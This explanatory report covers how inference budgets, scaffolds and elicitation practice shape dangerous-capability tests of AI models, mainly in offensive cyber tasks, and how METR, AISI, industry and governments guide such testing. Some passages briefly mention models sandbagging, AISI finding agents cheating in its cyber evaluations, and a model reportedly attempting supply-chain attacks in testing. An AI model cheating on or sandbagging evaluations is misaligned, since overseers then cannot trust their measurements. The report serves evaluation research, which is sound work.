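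At 10 million tokens, the same model would score about 17%. Reaching 50% would take roughly 660 million tokens per attempt. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because success rates can't exceed 100%, and the example is AISI's illustration rather than a measurement of one model. But it shows how testing with a small or even a moderately large budget can place a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

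Whether 25 short attempts would do as well as a single long one depends on how success is spread across tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed about 72% of the time, far more often than the single long attempt. If the model instead always solved the easiest 5% of tasks and never solved the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes. Short attempts tend to miss the kind of task that agents solved only after 10 million tokens.

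AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffolds. However, comparing models in the same type of scaffold suggested that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. The samples showed the trend but were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

### Cost per success

Individual runs were cheap, and the expense comes from running many tasks several times each. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for most others and close to $100 for a few hard ones.

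To help choose a budget, Irregular proposed cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, ten $10 attempts with two successes cost $50 per success. If the budget is very small, almost no attempt succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to agents that are stuck or have already made a fatal mistake. The measured curves for difficult challenges had this shape, and AISI suggests looking for the lowest point to avoid paying for unproductive tokens.

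The lowest point is a better guide to what a thrifty attacker would spend than to the most a model can do. In the 5% and 30% example, if tokens cost 20 cents per million and every attempt uses its whole budget, each success costs $8 at 2 million tokens and about $33 at 50 million. The extra $25 would hardly deter someone who wants to get into one particular company's network. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would miss every task that needs the larger budget.

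Newer models don't necessarily lower the average cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

### Seven benchmarks with the same scaffold

The March study covered only hacking. In June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The study ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one ReAct scaffold. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback from the scaffold on whether its answer was correct, and five times with only a confirmation that the answer had been saved.

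A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. To prevent endless loops, a second language model ended the attempt after three or more consecutive answers that meant the same thing. Compaction started at 130,000 tokens.

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the budget that published tests typically allow and measured what going beyond it added. Where the typical budget was a range, they counted from its upper end. The last column below divides their average gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, because the increases were very unequal:

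| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
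| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A larger inference budget barely raised scores on HealthBench, even at more than 600 times the usual amount, and raised them very little on SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on TerminalBench was similarly small in points, but its budget rose by little more than a third. Relative to that increase, its scores were climbing almost as fast as those on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

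This also explains an apparent contradiction between two AISI publications. McFadyen and colleagues describe little headroom in software engineering, while AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement comes at budgets below the baseline McFadyen and colleagues use. Whether a benchmark has headroom therefore depends a good deal on which budget is treated as typical.

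The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points is uncertain. It is based on 12 tasks, so it amounts to between one and two tasks, and the newer models may have trained on some of the public problems. For both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the variation around the average gain was nearly as large as the gain.

The other two benchmarks were AISI's own cyber tests. One has data from ten models on 71 CTFs, and the other has data from five models on a simulated network. All ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens.

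McFadyen and colleagues also compared model generations on six benchmarks. The newer models solved more tasks on all six, and on most of them solved each task more reliably, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next, because the newly solved tasks include harder ones that take longer.

### When is it realistic to tell a model that it is wrong?

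Some of these gains depend on information that a real user may not have. The table below gives the gain from allowing further answers after the first one, with and without feedback, and the gain from splitting the full budget into ten separate attempts instead of spending it on one:

| Benchmark | More answers, no feedback | More answers, with feedback | Ten attempts instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
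| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, it nearly tripled the gain, and models kept finding correct answers through a dozen submissions. But people who need an expert's answer to a hard question don't have an examiner to tell them when an answer is wrong. Programmers can get this feedback more naturally by running tests. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

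The "no feedback" column also includes some help, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The 28-point gain from separate attempts on HealthBench is likewise useful only to someone who can tell which of ten pieces of medical advice is the best.

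Hacking fits the feedback condition better than most subjects, since an attacker can usually see at once whether an attempt worked. AISI collected its cyber data only with feedback, so it did not measure how much the scores would fall without it. A wrong guess on a live network may also crash a service or set off an alarm, but AISI's ranges did not penalize alerts. Feedback is much slower in dangerous biology, so the cyber results are a poor basis for expecting similar gains there.

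The results for separate attempts partly answer the earlier question about 25 short runs. Splitting the budget helped a lot on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, which need no tools, but only a little on the three where an agent builds something step by step. On those three, ten attempts did better than a single attempt only near the full budget, for example at 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each of the ten attempts was too short to make meaningful progress.

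On every benchmark, newer models gained less from separate attempts than older models did. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. In 2024, METR found the reverse on its research tasks, where the best of many 30-minute attempts beat one eight-hour run. Testers who still rely on many short attempts could now be underestimating the strongest models.

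### Two hours or fourteen

AISI calls the relation between budget and performance a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound.

AISI recalculated its 80% time horizon for hacking tasks at different token budgets. For the strongest models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

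A larger budget also made progress look faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon, measured at 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

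AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own CTFs, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need. The relation was close to proportional: in the fitted curves, tokens grew with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task 60 times as long needs roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, but this rises faster than the fitted curves, so it is at most a rough guide.

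Running out of tokens can't be the only obstacle. If it were, a budget 20 times as large should let a model finish tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only about sevenfold. Agents seem to fail more often as tasks get longer, even with plenty of budget left, and an 80% success rate is a demanding standard.

Some of the late successes may come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to find a shortcut. How much this affects the horizons is unknown.

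AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. For its own CTFs, the minimum is probably more than 50 million tokens, because none of the ten models' scores had levelled off at that budget, and AISI says the latest models scored higher still at 100 million and beyond. It is also working on ways to forecast these scores from runs with smaller budgets, and it has released a tool, optstop, that keeps repeating a test only where the result is still uncertain.

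### Do METR's software tasks behave the same way?

The relationship between the tokens an agent needs and the time a person needs is similar on METR's tasks and AISI's. But AISI noted that METR's results suggest scores may not keep rising at high budgets on all software tasks. When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the time horizon hardly changed.

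Both findings can be true, because extra tokens stop helping once an agent has enough for the longest task it can solve. If METR's suite contains few tasks that Opus 4.5 can solve but that need more than 8 million tokens, the curve should flatten early. The SWE-Bench Pro curve may have flattened for the same reason.

Results differ on MirrorCode, a benchmark of longer tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, in which models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. So the benefit of a larger budget probably depends less on whether a task involves software or hacking than on whether it leaves room for long, checkable work.

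### ExploitBench and the limits of a bigger budget

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on a task that looked out of reach for most of them, whatever help they had. It uses 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the source code, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and has to build a working attack against the unpatched version with all its usual defences on. A grader checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

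Each model had 300 turns, each made up of a round of thinking and a tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than dollars because token prices differed so much between developers, and rather than hours because some companies' servers respond more slowly. The model could submit its work to the grader any number of times. This is realistic because a real attacker can also practise on a private copy of the browser.

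Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. In the standard setup, only GPT-5.5 took control of what the program would execute next, and on only one bug. It achieved full code execution on that bug when run in OpenAI's own command-line agent. No other public model achieved full code execution in any setup, even with coaching partway through. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41 bugs in the same standard setup and 300 turns.

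Budget clearly doesn't explain the gap between Mythos Preview and the other models. A comparison at 300 turns can't show whether the public models would have got further with 3,000. The coaching and the companies' own agents made little difference to how far models got, which suggests that the models lacked a skill rather than time. Lee and Brumley conclude that such aids mainly reduce the time and money needed.

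Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon overcame this barrier with a perfect score on the public ExploitBench. Unless OpenAI's run used far more turns than Lee and Brumley allowed, a newer model did what a larger budget had not been shown to do.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its designers planted weak points that form a route through the network, and AISI acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders at the time.

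A tenfold larger token budget added about 6 steps to Claude Opus 4.6's average, compared with about 8 steps gained from eighteen months of new models. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps with 100 million tokens. Individual Opus 4.6 runs ranged from 11 to 22 steps, and the best took around 10 hours and cost about $80.

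Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that it was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No model finished with less than 30 million tokens, so Mythos Preview would have failed every time under the 10-million-token limit. Opus 4.6 failed every time even with 100 million tokens, so finishing the range took a better model as well as a larger budget.

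Token counts are also a poor guide to what an attacker would pay. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts AISI's costs for one 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the range as Opus 4.5, so a token budget that seems too large to be realistic in a test may be normal for attackers a year later.

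### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range follows many standard defensive practices, and nobody deliberately added a way to break in.

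AISI expected the range to last. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had broken it in every completed run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

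The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and the network had automated security controls but no team monitoring it and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started much like an attacker already inside the network. The next version will test breaking in and moving around inside separately. The range was smaller than most company networks, which left fewer ways in but less to search. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as a lower bound.

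The newer models account for most of the change on Zero Energy from no successes to success on every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, even though The Decoder reports that it nearly completed The Last Ones, another hacking test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, reports a similar jump on different tests. Success on hard challenges against real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14% to 63%, although neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A larger budget may also have contributed on Zero Energy, since AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Testing this would require a capability curve for GPT-5.6 Sol that extends well past the budget at which the Astra models succeeded.

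The budget determined whether a tester could see the new ability at all. With a five-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero out of 12, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved the range in at least half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half, so the newer model would have looked clearly more capable. Given enough time, both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, and the measured difference between them was in speed and cost.

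## What do the published guidelines tell testers to do?

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for the decisions testers have to make in a dangerous capability test: which scaffold to use, whether to fine-tune, what budget to set and when to stop. It also published an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm by acting on its own. Industry bodies and governments have since published less specific guidelines.

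METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of post-training enhancement. Doing all of that enhancement before every test would take too long, so testers do some basic elicitation, look at why the model still fails, and judge which failures somebody else could easily fix. Actively trying to raise the score also makes it harder for a developer to get a low score with a model that sandbags on the particular tasks in the test.

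### METR's procedure

Basic elicitation includes at least some fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and behaves like an agent. Testers should use the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and see their output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. If testers have several versions of a model or scaffold, they should use the one that scores highest.

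METR added a check that a new model should not be noticeably worse than the previous generation at basic agent skills. Six months later, o1-preview failed this check in METR's basic scaffold, and METR changed the scaffold.

Testers then work on a development set, a group of tasks reserved for practice. They run the model, find the main causes of failure, fix what they can and repeat. The reported score comes from a separate test set. For both sets, they read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds:

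| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on almost any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
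| Tradeoff: an easy fix here may cause trouble on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and leave any that remain |

One of METR's examples is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. Suppose the task is to repair a web server. The agent edits a configuration file, never restarts the server, and submits after using 30,000 of its 500,000 tokens.

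The tester first looks for a bug, such as a scaffold that told the agent it had almost no budget left. A failure caused by a bug is always spurious. If there is no bug, the tester asks whether an attentive person who knew nothing about web servers could have spotted the mistake, and whether the agent repeatedly errs in the same direction, here by submitting too early rather than too late. Such a person clearly could have spotted this mistake, so the failure is spurious if the agent also repeatedly submits too early.

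To discourage early submission, the tester changes the scaffold on the development set to show the agent its remaining budget and remind it to check its work. If the agent still submits too early on the test set, the tester can rerun the task, continue the run from the point of submission, or count the run as a success.

A rerun may fail in a different way. The agent might restart the server, see an error message and not understand it, which counts as a real failure. Or the reminder might make the agent check so often that it runs out of tokens on longer tasks, which is a tradeoff.

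The choice among these remedies can change the score a lot. Suppose a model succeeds on 40 of 100 test tasks, and 30 of its failures are spurious, 20 are real and 10 are tradeoffs. If the tester reruns the spurious failures and half of them succeed, the score is 55%. If the tester counts all the spurious failures as successes, the score is 70%, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 80%. METR allows all three approaches. In METR's experience with models before o1, only about half of the likely-spurious failures were easy to fix, so counting them all as successes is probably too generous.

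### When METR's testers can stop

Testers can stop working on the development set once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five biggest causes. The number five is arbitrary, but it prevents testers from giving up after one prompt or continuing indefinitely.

METR's example protocol also sets a minimum token budget of twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the minimum would be about $7 for a two-minute task and $1,600 for an eight-hour task. For The Last Ones, at 20 expert hours, it would be $4,000, about 47 times the cost of one 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6. Because METR set the minimum in money, it buys more tokens as prices fall. AISI instead searches for minimum informative budgets by starting from the point where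 extra tokens stop helping the model.

If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer runs all the tasks again. It repeats this until the whole interval is below the threshold, with a statistical correction for checking repeatedly. If it stops before then, it treats the model as above the threshold.

METR lists several warning signs that should make testers distrust a score. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or a lucky guess may be enough to score well. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the total score falls after testers exclude or redo runs they considered spurious failures, METR treats this as evidence of gaming, because such corrections should not lower it.

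METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which should then score the same as it would without the lock.

At the end, the testers sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They only have to rule out improvements that are already known and would predictably help, not the possibility that another team could try 100 ideas and find one that works.

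Even an honest declaration can be wrong, because it depends on what the testers know. METR recommends having another team try to beat the score, and later comparing the predicted capabilities with what agents actually do. In Cyber Apocalypse, for example, only a rival's much better score revealed the missing connection in Palisade's harness. METR would class a tooling failure like this as spurious if a general fix existed, so the testers should not have left those tasks as ordinary failures.

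An outside reviewer can check much of this from the transcripts. Testers have to explain every failed test run, and the reviewer can see whether they classified each failure correctly and tried to fix similar ones on the development set. The reviewer still has to decide what counts as an easy fix, which is harder for more specialised tasks.

METR called its recommendations informed guesses. When it published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not shown by experiment that failures naturally fall into these three groups or respond to fixes as it expected.

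### What industry and governments added

The AI Security Institute wrote its 2025 protocol because teams were eliciting models inconsistently and their methods often didn't work on other models and tasks. The protocol is mainly a checklist for running a fair experiment. It tells researchers to choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test data out of the tuning process. It also tells them to report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

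The institute's checklist also includes finding and fixing egregious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. Its researchers regard elicitation as partly a craft, and they treat the advice on the more creative aspects of the work as provisional. They can use the protocol to help show that one setup is better than another, but they still have to judge whether the better one is good enough. The techniques in the institute's summary do not include fine-tuning.

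The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging practice among AI developers, mainly the Forum's own members. Testers work with the teams that post-trained the model, who know which methods suit it. They keep a "low-refusal" version of the model for testing and may train it further on the dangerous capability.

The Forum and METR sort failures in nearly the same way, but they define the middle group differently. METR asks whether a fix would work across tasks, and the Forum asks whether a specific attacker could overcome the problem in a particular context. Suppose the model's browser can't display one unusual website. METR would call this a tradeoff, because a tester can't write special code for every site. But an attacker who cares only about that site could write the code in an afternoon. Treating tradeoffs as fixable is therefore the safer of METR's two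 options when testing for misuse.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) says testers should maximise the model's performance by adjusting prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means. If attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should account for the difference when they interpret the results. The document is the second public draft of a voluntary guideline. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI centre is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

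In January 2026, that centre released a separate draft on automated benchmark tests, which is also voluntary, and asked for comments by 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The newest official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), builds on this draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that includes the US and the UK, published it for outside evaluators. It gives detailed advice on prompts, settings and record-keeping but does not cover agent tests. Scaffolds accounted for many of the largest gains since 2023, but for advice on designing them, the Network refers readers to NIST's draft, two research papers and METR's 2024 example protocol.

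The main differences are as follows:

| Subject | METR | Frontier Model Forum | U.S. AI Safety Institute | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | At least basic training as an agent | Low-refusal version, perhaps with further training | One way to maximise the score | Not covered |
| Scaffold | Best available, with a stated minimum | What relevant attackers could use | Adjust to maximise the score | Left to other documents |
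| Budget | At least twice the cost of human labour | What relevant attackers would invest | No set amount | No set amount; balance precision and cost |
| When to stop | After fixing spurious failures and the main other causes | When the effort matches relevant attackers | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Reporting | Explain every failed test run | Reasons for thresholds, limitations, possibly error margins | Enough detail to repeat each test | Every change, including discarded settings |
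| Outside review | Check transcripts; have another team try to beat the score | Optional internal reviewers; outside assessment not covered | Share records where appropriate | Records let others judge whether the test was fair |
| Left to judgment | Which fixes are easy; the size of the margin | Which attackers matter; what score is dangerous | How much to adjust for stronger attackers | Which steps to skip when money is short |

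The time allowed also differs. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The Forum reports that developers' tests of specific dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results raise concerns. A team with a few days could hardly fine-tune a model, work through its five biggest causes of failure and read every failed test run.

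### Should testers match attackers or seek the maximum?

The Frontier Model Forum bases the amount of elicitation effort on what relevant attackers would realistically achieve, given their resources and other tools. For a model only slightly better than the last one, testers may be able to reuse earlier estimates of how much elicitation adds, but a large jump in capability calls for more experiments. The AI Security Institute similarly considers how well different attackers can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can afford.

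This approach gives testers a stopping point, connects the score to a particular threat, and helps them choose the number of attempts. An appendix to the US draft points out that a hacker can debug an exploit many times against a local copy of the target, but needs it to work more reliably against a closely monitored remote system. Pass@k with a large k suits the first case, and the single-attempt success rate suits the second.

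To match attackers, testers need to know what attackers can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, resources and niche expertise accurately. This is hardest when the attacker could be a state or when the model acts on its own, although testers can still ask what an autonomous model could do in a well-prepared environment.

These are reasons to aim for the maximum, and another is that a score from the strongest available setup remains useful even if the testers misjudged who would attack. But an instruction to maximise performance gives testers no stopping point, because they can always try another prompt or use another million tokens. METR encourages as much elicitation as possible, but its stopping rule allows testers to stop short of the maximum, and its target is the performance that a plausible amount of further work could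 achieve.

The amount of elicitation needed also depends on what the tester wants to claim. Showing that a model lacks an ability takes far more work than showing that it has one, because a failure proves less than a success. The US draft describes a way to reduce that work in some cases, which is to use tasks considerably easier than the harmful one. If a model can't find security flaws in short snippets of code, it is unlikely to find them in a large, well-defended program. The easier tests still need a decent setup, but the difference in difficulty leaves some room for error.

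Matching elicitation effort to the expected attacker therefore works best for misuse by people with modest resources, while the developer keeps the weights secure. The stronger or less predictable the attacker, the closer testers need to get to eliciting the model's full capability. They also need to get close to it when testing autonomous models.

### Allowing for later improvements

Whichever target testers choose, a better scaffold may appear a month after release. METR's example protocol deals with this by adjusting the score before comparing it with a danger threshold. It divides tasks into levels, starting with tasks that take a person 1 to 4 minutes, and each level covers times four times as long as the one before. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get L. The horizon in hours is then

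H = 4^L / 60

This calculation predates the 50% time horizon that METR now reports. Suppose an agent succeeds on 100% of tasks at the easiest level, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four, and none above that. L is 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. If the tester expects later elicitation to raise the 80% to 90%, the 50% to 70% and the 10% to 30%, L rises by 0.5 and the horizon doubles to 3.4 hours. The tester then compares the 3.4-hour horizon with the threshold.

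METR offered only one such threshold, as a very conservative starting point. It considered a model with a horizon below one hour unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer scaled it up fourfold. The best models passed that point long ago, and METR did not feel able to defend recommendations for higher scores.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a buffer, giving results an expiry date, or both. The US draft has a different remedy for red teams that test a model's safeguards with fewer resources than an attacker would have. Developers can give them extra access to the model or divide a complex task into parts. This makes success easier, which makes up for some of the missing time and skill.

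An expiry date seems more dependable than a buffer as long as the developer controls the model, because past gains don't reliably predict the size of the next one. A buffer based on METR's 8-point gain with GPT-4 would have been far too small for Opus 4.5's 36-point gain on CORE-Bench. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't withdraw them after a worrying retest, so the buffer has to be large enough from the start.

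### Can testers elicit too much?

Testers who keep adjusting a setup may end up fitting it to the specific tasks they are using. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers tuning on the data used for the final score to be one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: 2 to 5 tasks for early exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the last set until tuning is over.

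Palisade's InterCode-CTF result lacked this safeguard. But when a test is small, the held-back tasks may be too few to give a precise score. A quarter of the 40 CTFs in *Cybench* is 10 tasks. If a model solves 5 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, which is too wide for most safety decisions. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more, so testers of dangerous capabilities often need to write more tasks.

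Overfitting can also lower a score and lead to under-elicitation, because a scaffold full of advice for the development tasks may mislead the model on the test set. If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR recommends also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks.

A related complaint is that heavy elicitation exaggerates the danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests then fail to confirm. But in that case, the main problem is that the benchmark tasks, which the model really did solve, were too unlike the real harm. A worse scaffold would lower the score without making the tasks more realistic.

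METR's rules favour high scores. Testers may change a spurious failure to a success, but they may exclude a success that looks memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution. A high score alone isn't enough. They may change and rerun a suspiciously easy task only if it contains a clear bug or a new test with people shows that it has become easier.

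The rules are lopsided because a developer usually benefits from a low score and could otherwise explain away inconvenient successes. They also produce more false alarms. METR responds that when a model crosses a threshold, the developer will often first pause and develop better tests, rather than adopt expensive safeguards at once. METR admits that this too could be abused, since a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the result it wants.

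Preregistration, or recording the plan before the test begins, would make that harder. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as optional and sometimes undesirable because testers often discover flaws in their methods only during the test. To allow for this, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval* that evaluators register their plan, remain free to change it, and report and justify each departure. This suits elicitation fairly well because testers can't know in advance which prompt will work, but they can specify the attacker they have in mind, set aside the final tasks, and say what would make them stop.

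## What do developers and outside evaluators do in practice?

Most published safety frameworks include a promise about elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies a shared intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities. The promises differ in how much work they require, and Anthropic's has become less specific since 2023.

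### Anthropic's promise, from 1% of training cost to "significant effort"

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a cost limit for elicitation. Whether a model needed a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, depended on what it could do immediately and what it could do after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work meant using the best techniques Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompting.

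Under the policy, Anthropic would also stop offering a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if the model turned out to be under-elicited and could in fact pass the danger tests. A test score could also stop training. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the early policy committed Anthropic to pausing if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards for it weren't ready.

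Anthropic dropped the 1% figure in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), evaluators were instead to match the efforts expected of potential attackers and estimate informally how later research would improve the model. The 1% figure was crude. Wei and colleagues greatly improved a hacking agent for less than $36, while 1% of the cost of a very expensive training run is more than most attackers can afford.

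But a specific rule makes it easier to notice when a company falls short. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) listed where it had not followed the first version to the letter. Some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Best-of-N means generating several answers and keeping the best. These techniques are among the least resource-intensive. Another round of tests had finished three days late because the testers were still improving their elicitation.

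Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It started tracking gaps in elicitation systematically and lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six so testers would not have to rush.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no rule about elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that documents those evaluations and their results. It writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California law, also describes how the company evaluates capabilities. But under the policy, a test without chain-of-thought prompting would no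 longer break any specific clause. A reader would have to spot the omission in a Risk Report or in the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's promise is mostly about how to interpret a score. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added a line that treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound. It repeated the line almost word for word in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it uses alongside the older document. Calling a score a lower bound doesn't commit OpenAI to any amount of work to raise it.

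In the 2026 document, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This precaution partly protects against under-elicitation, as long as decision-makers doubt the test result enough to apply it.

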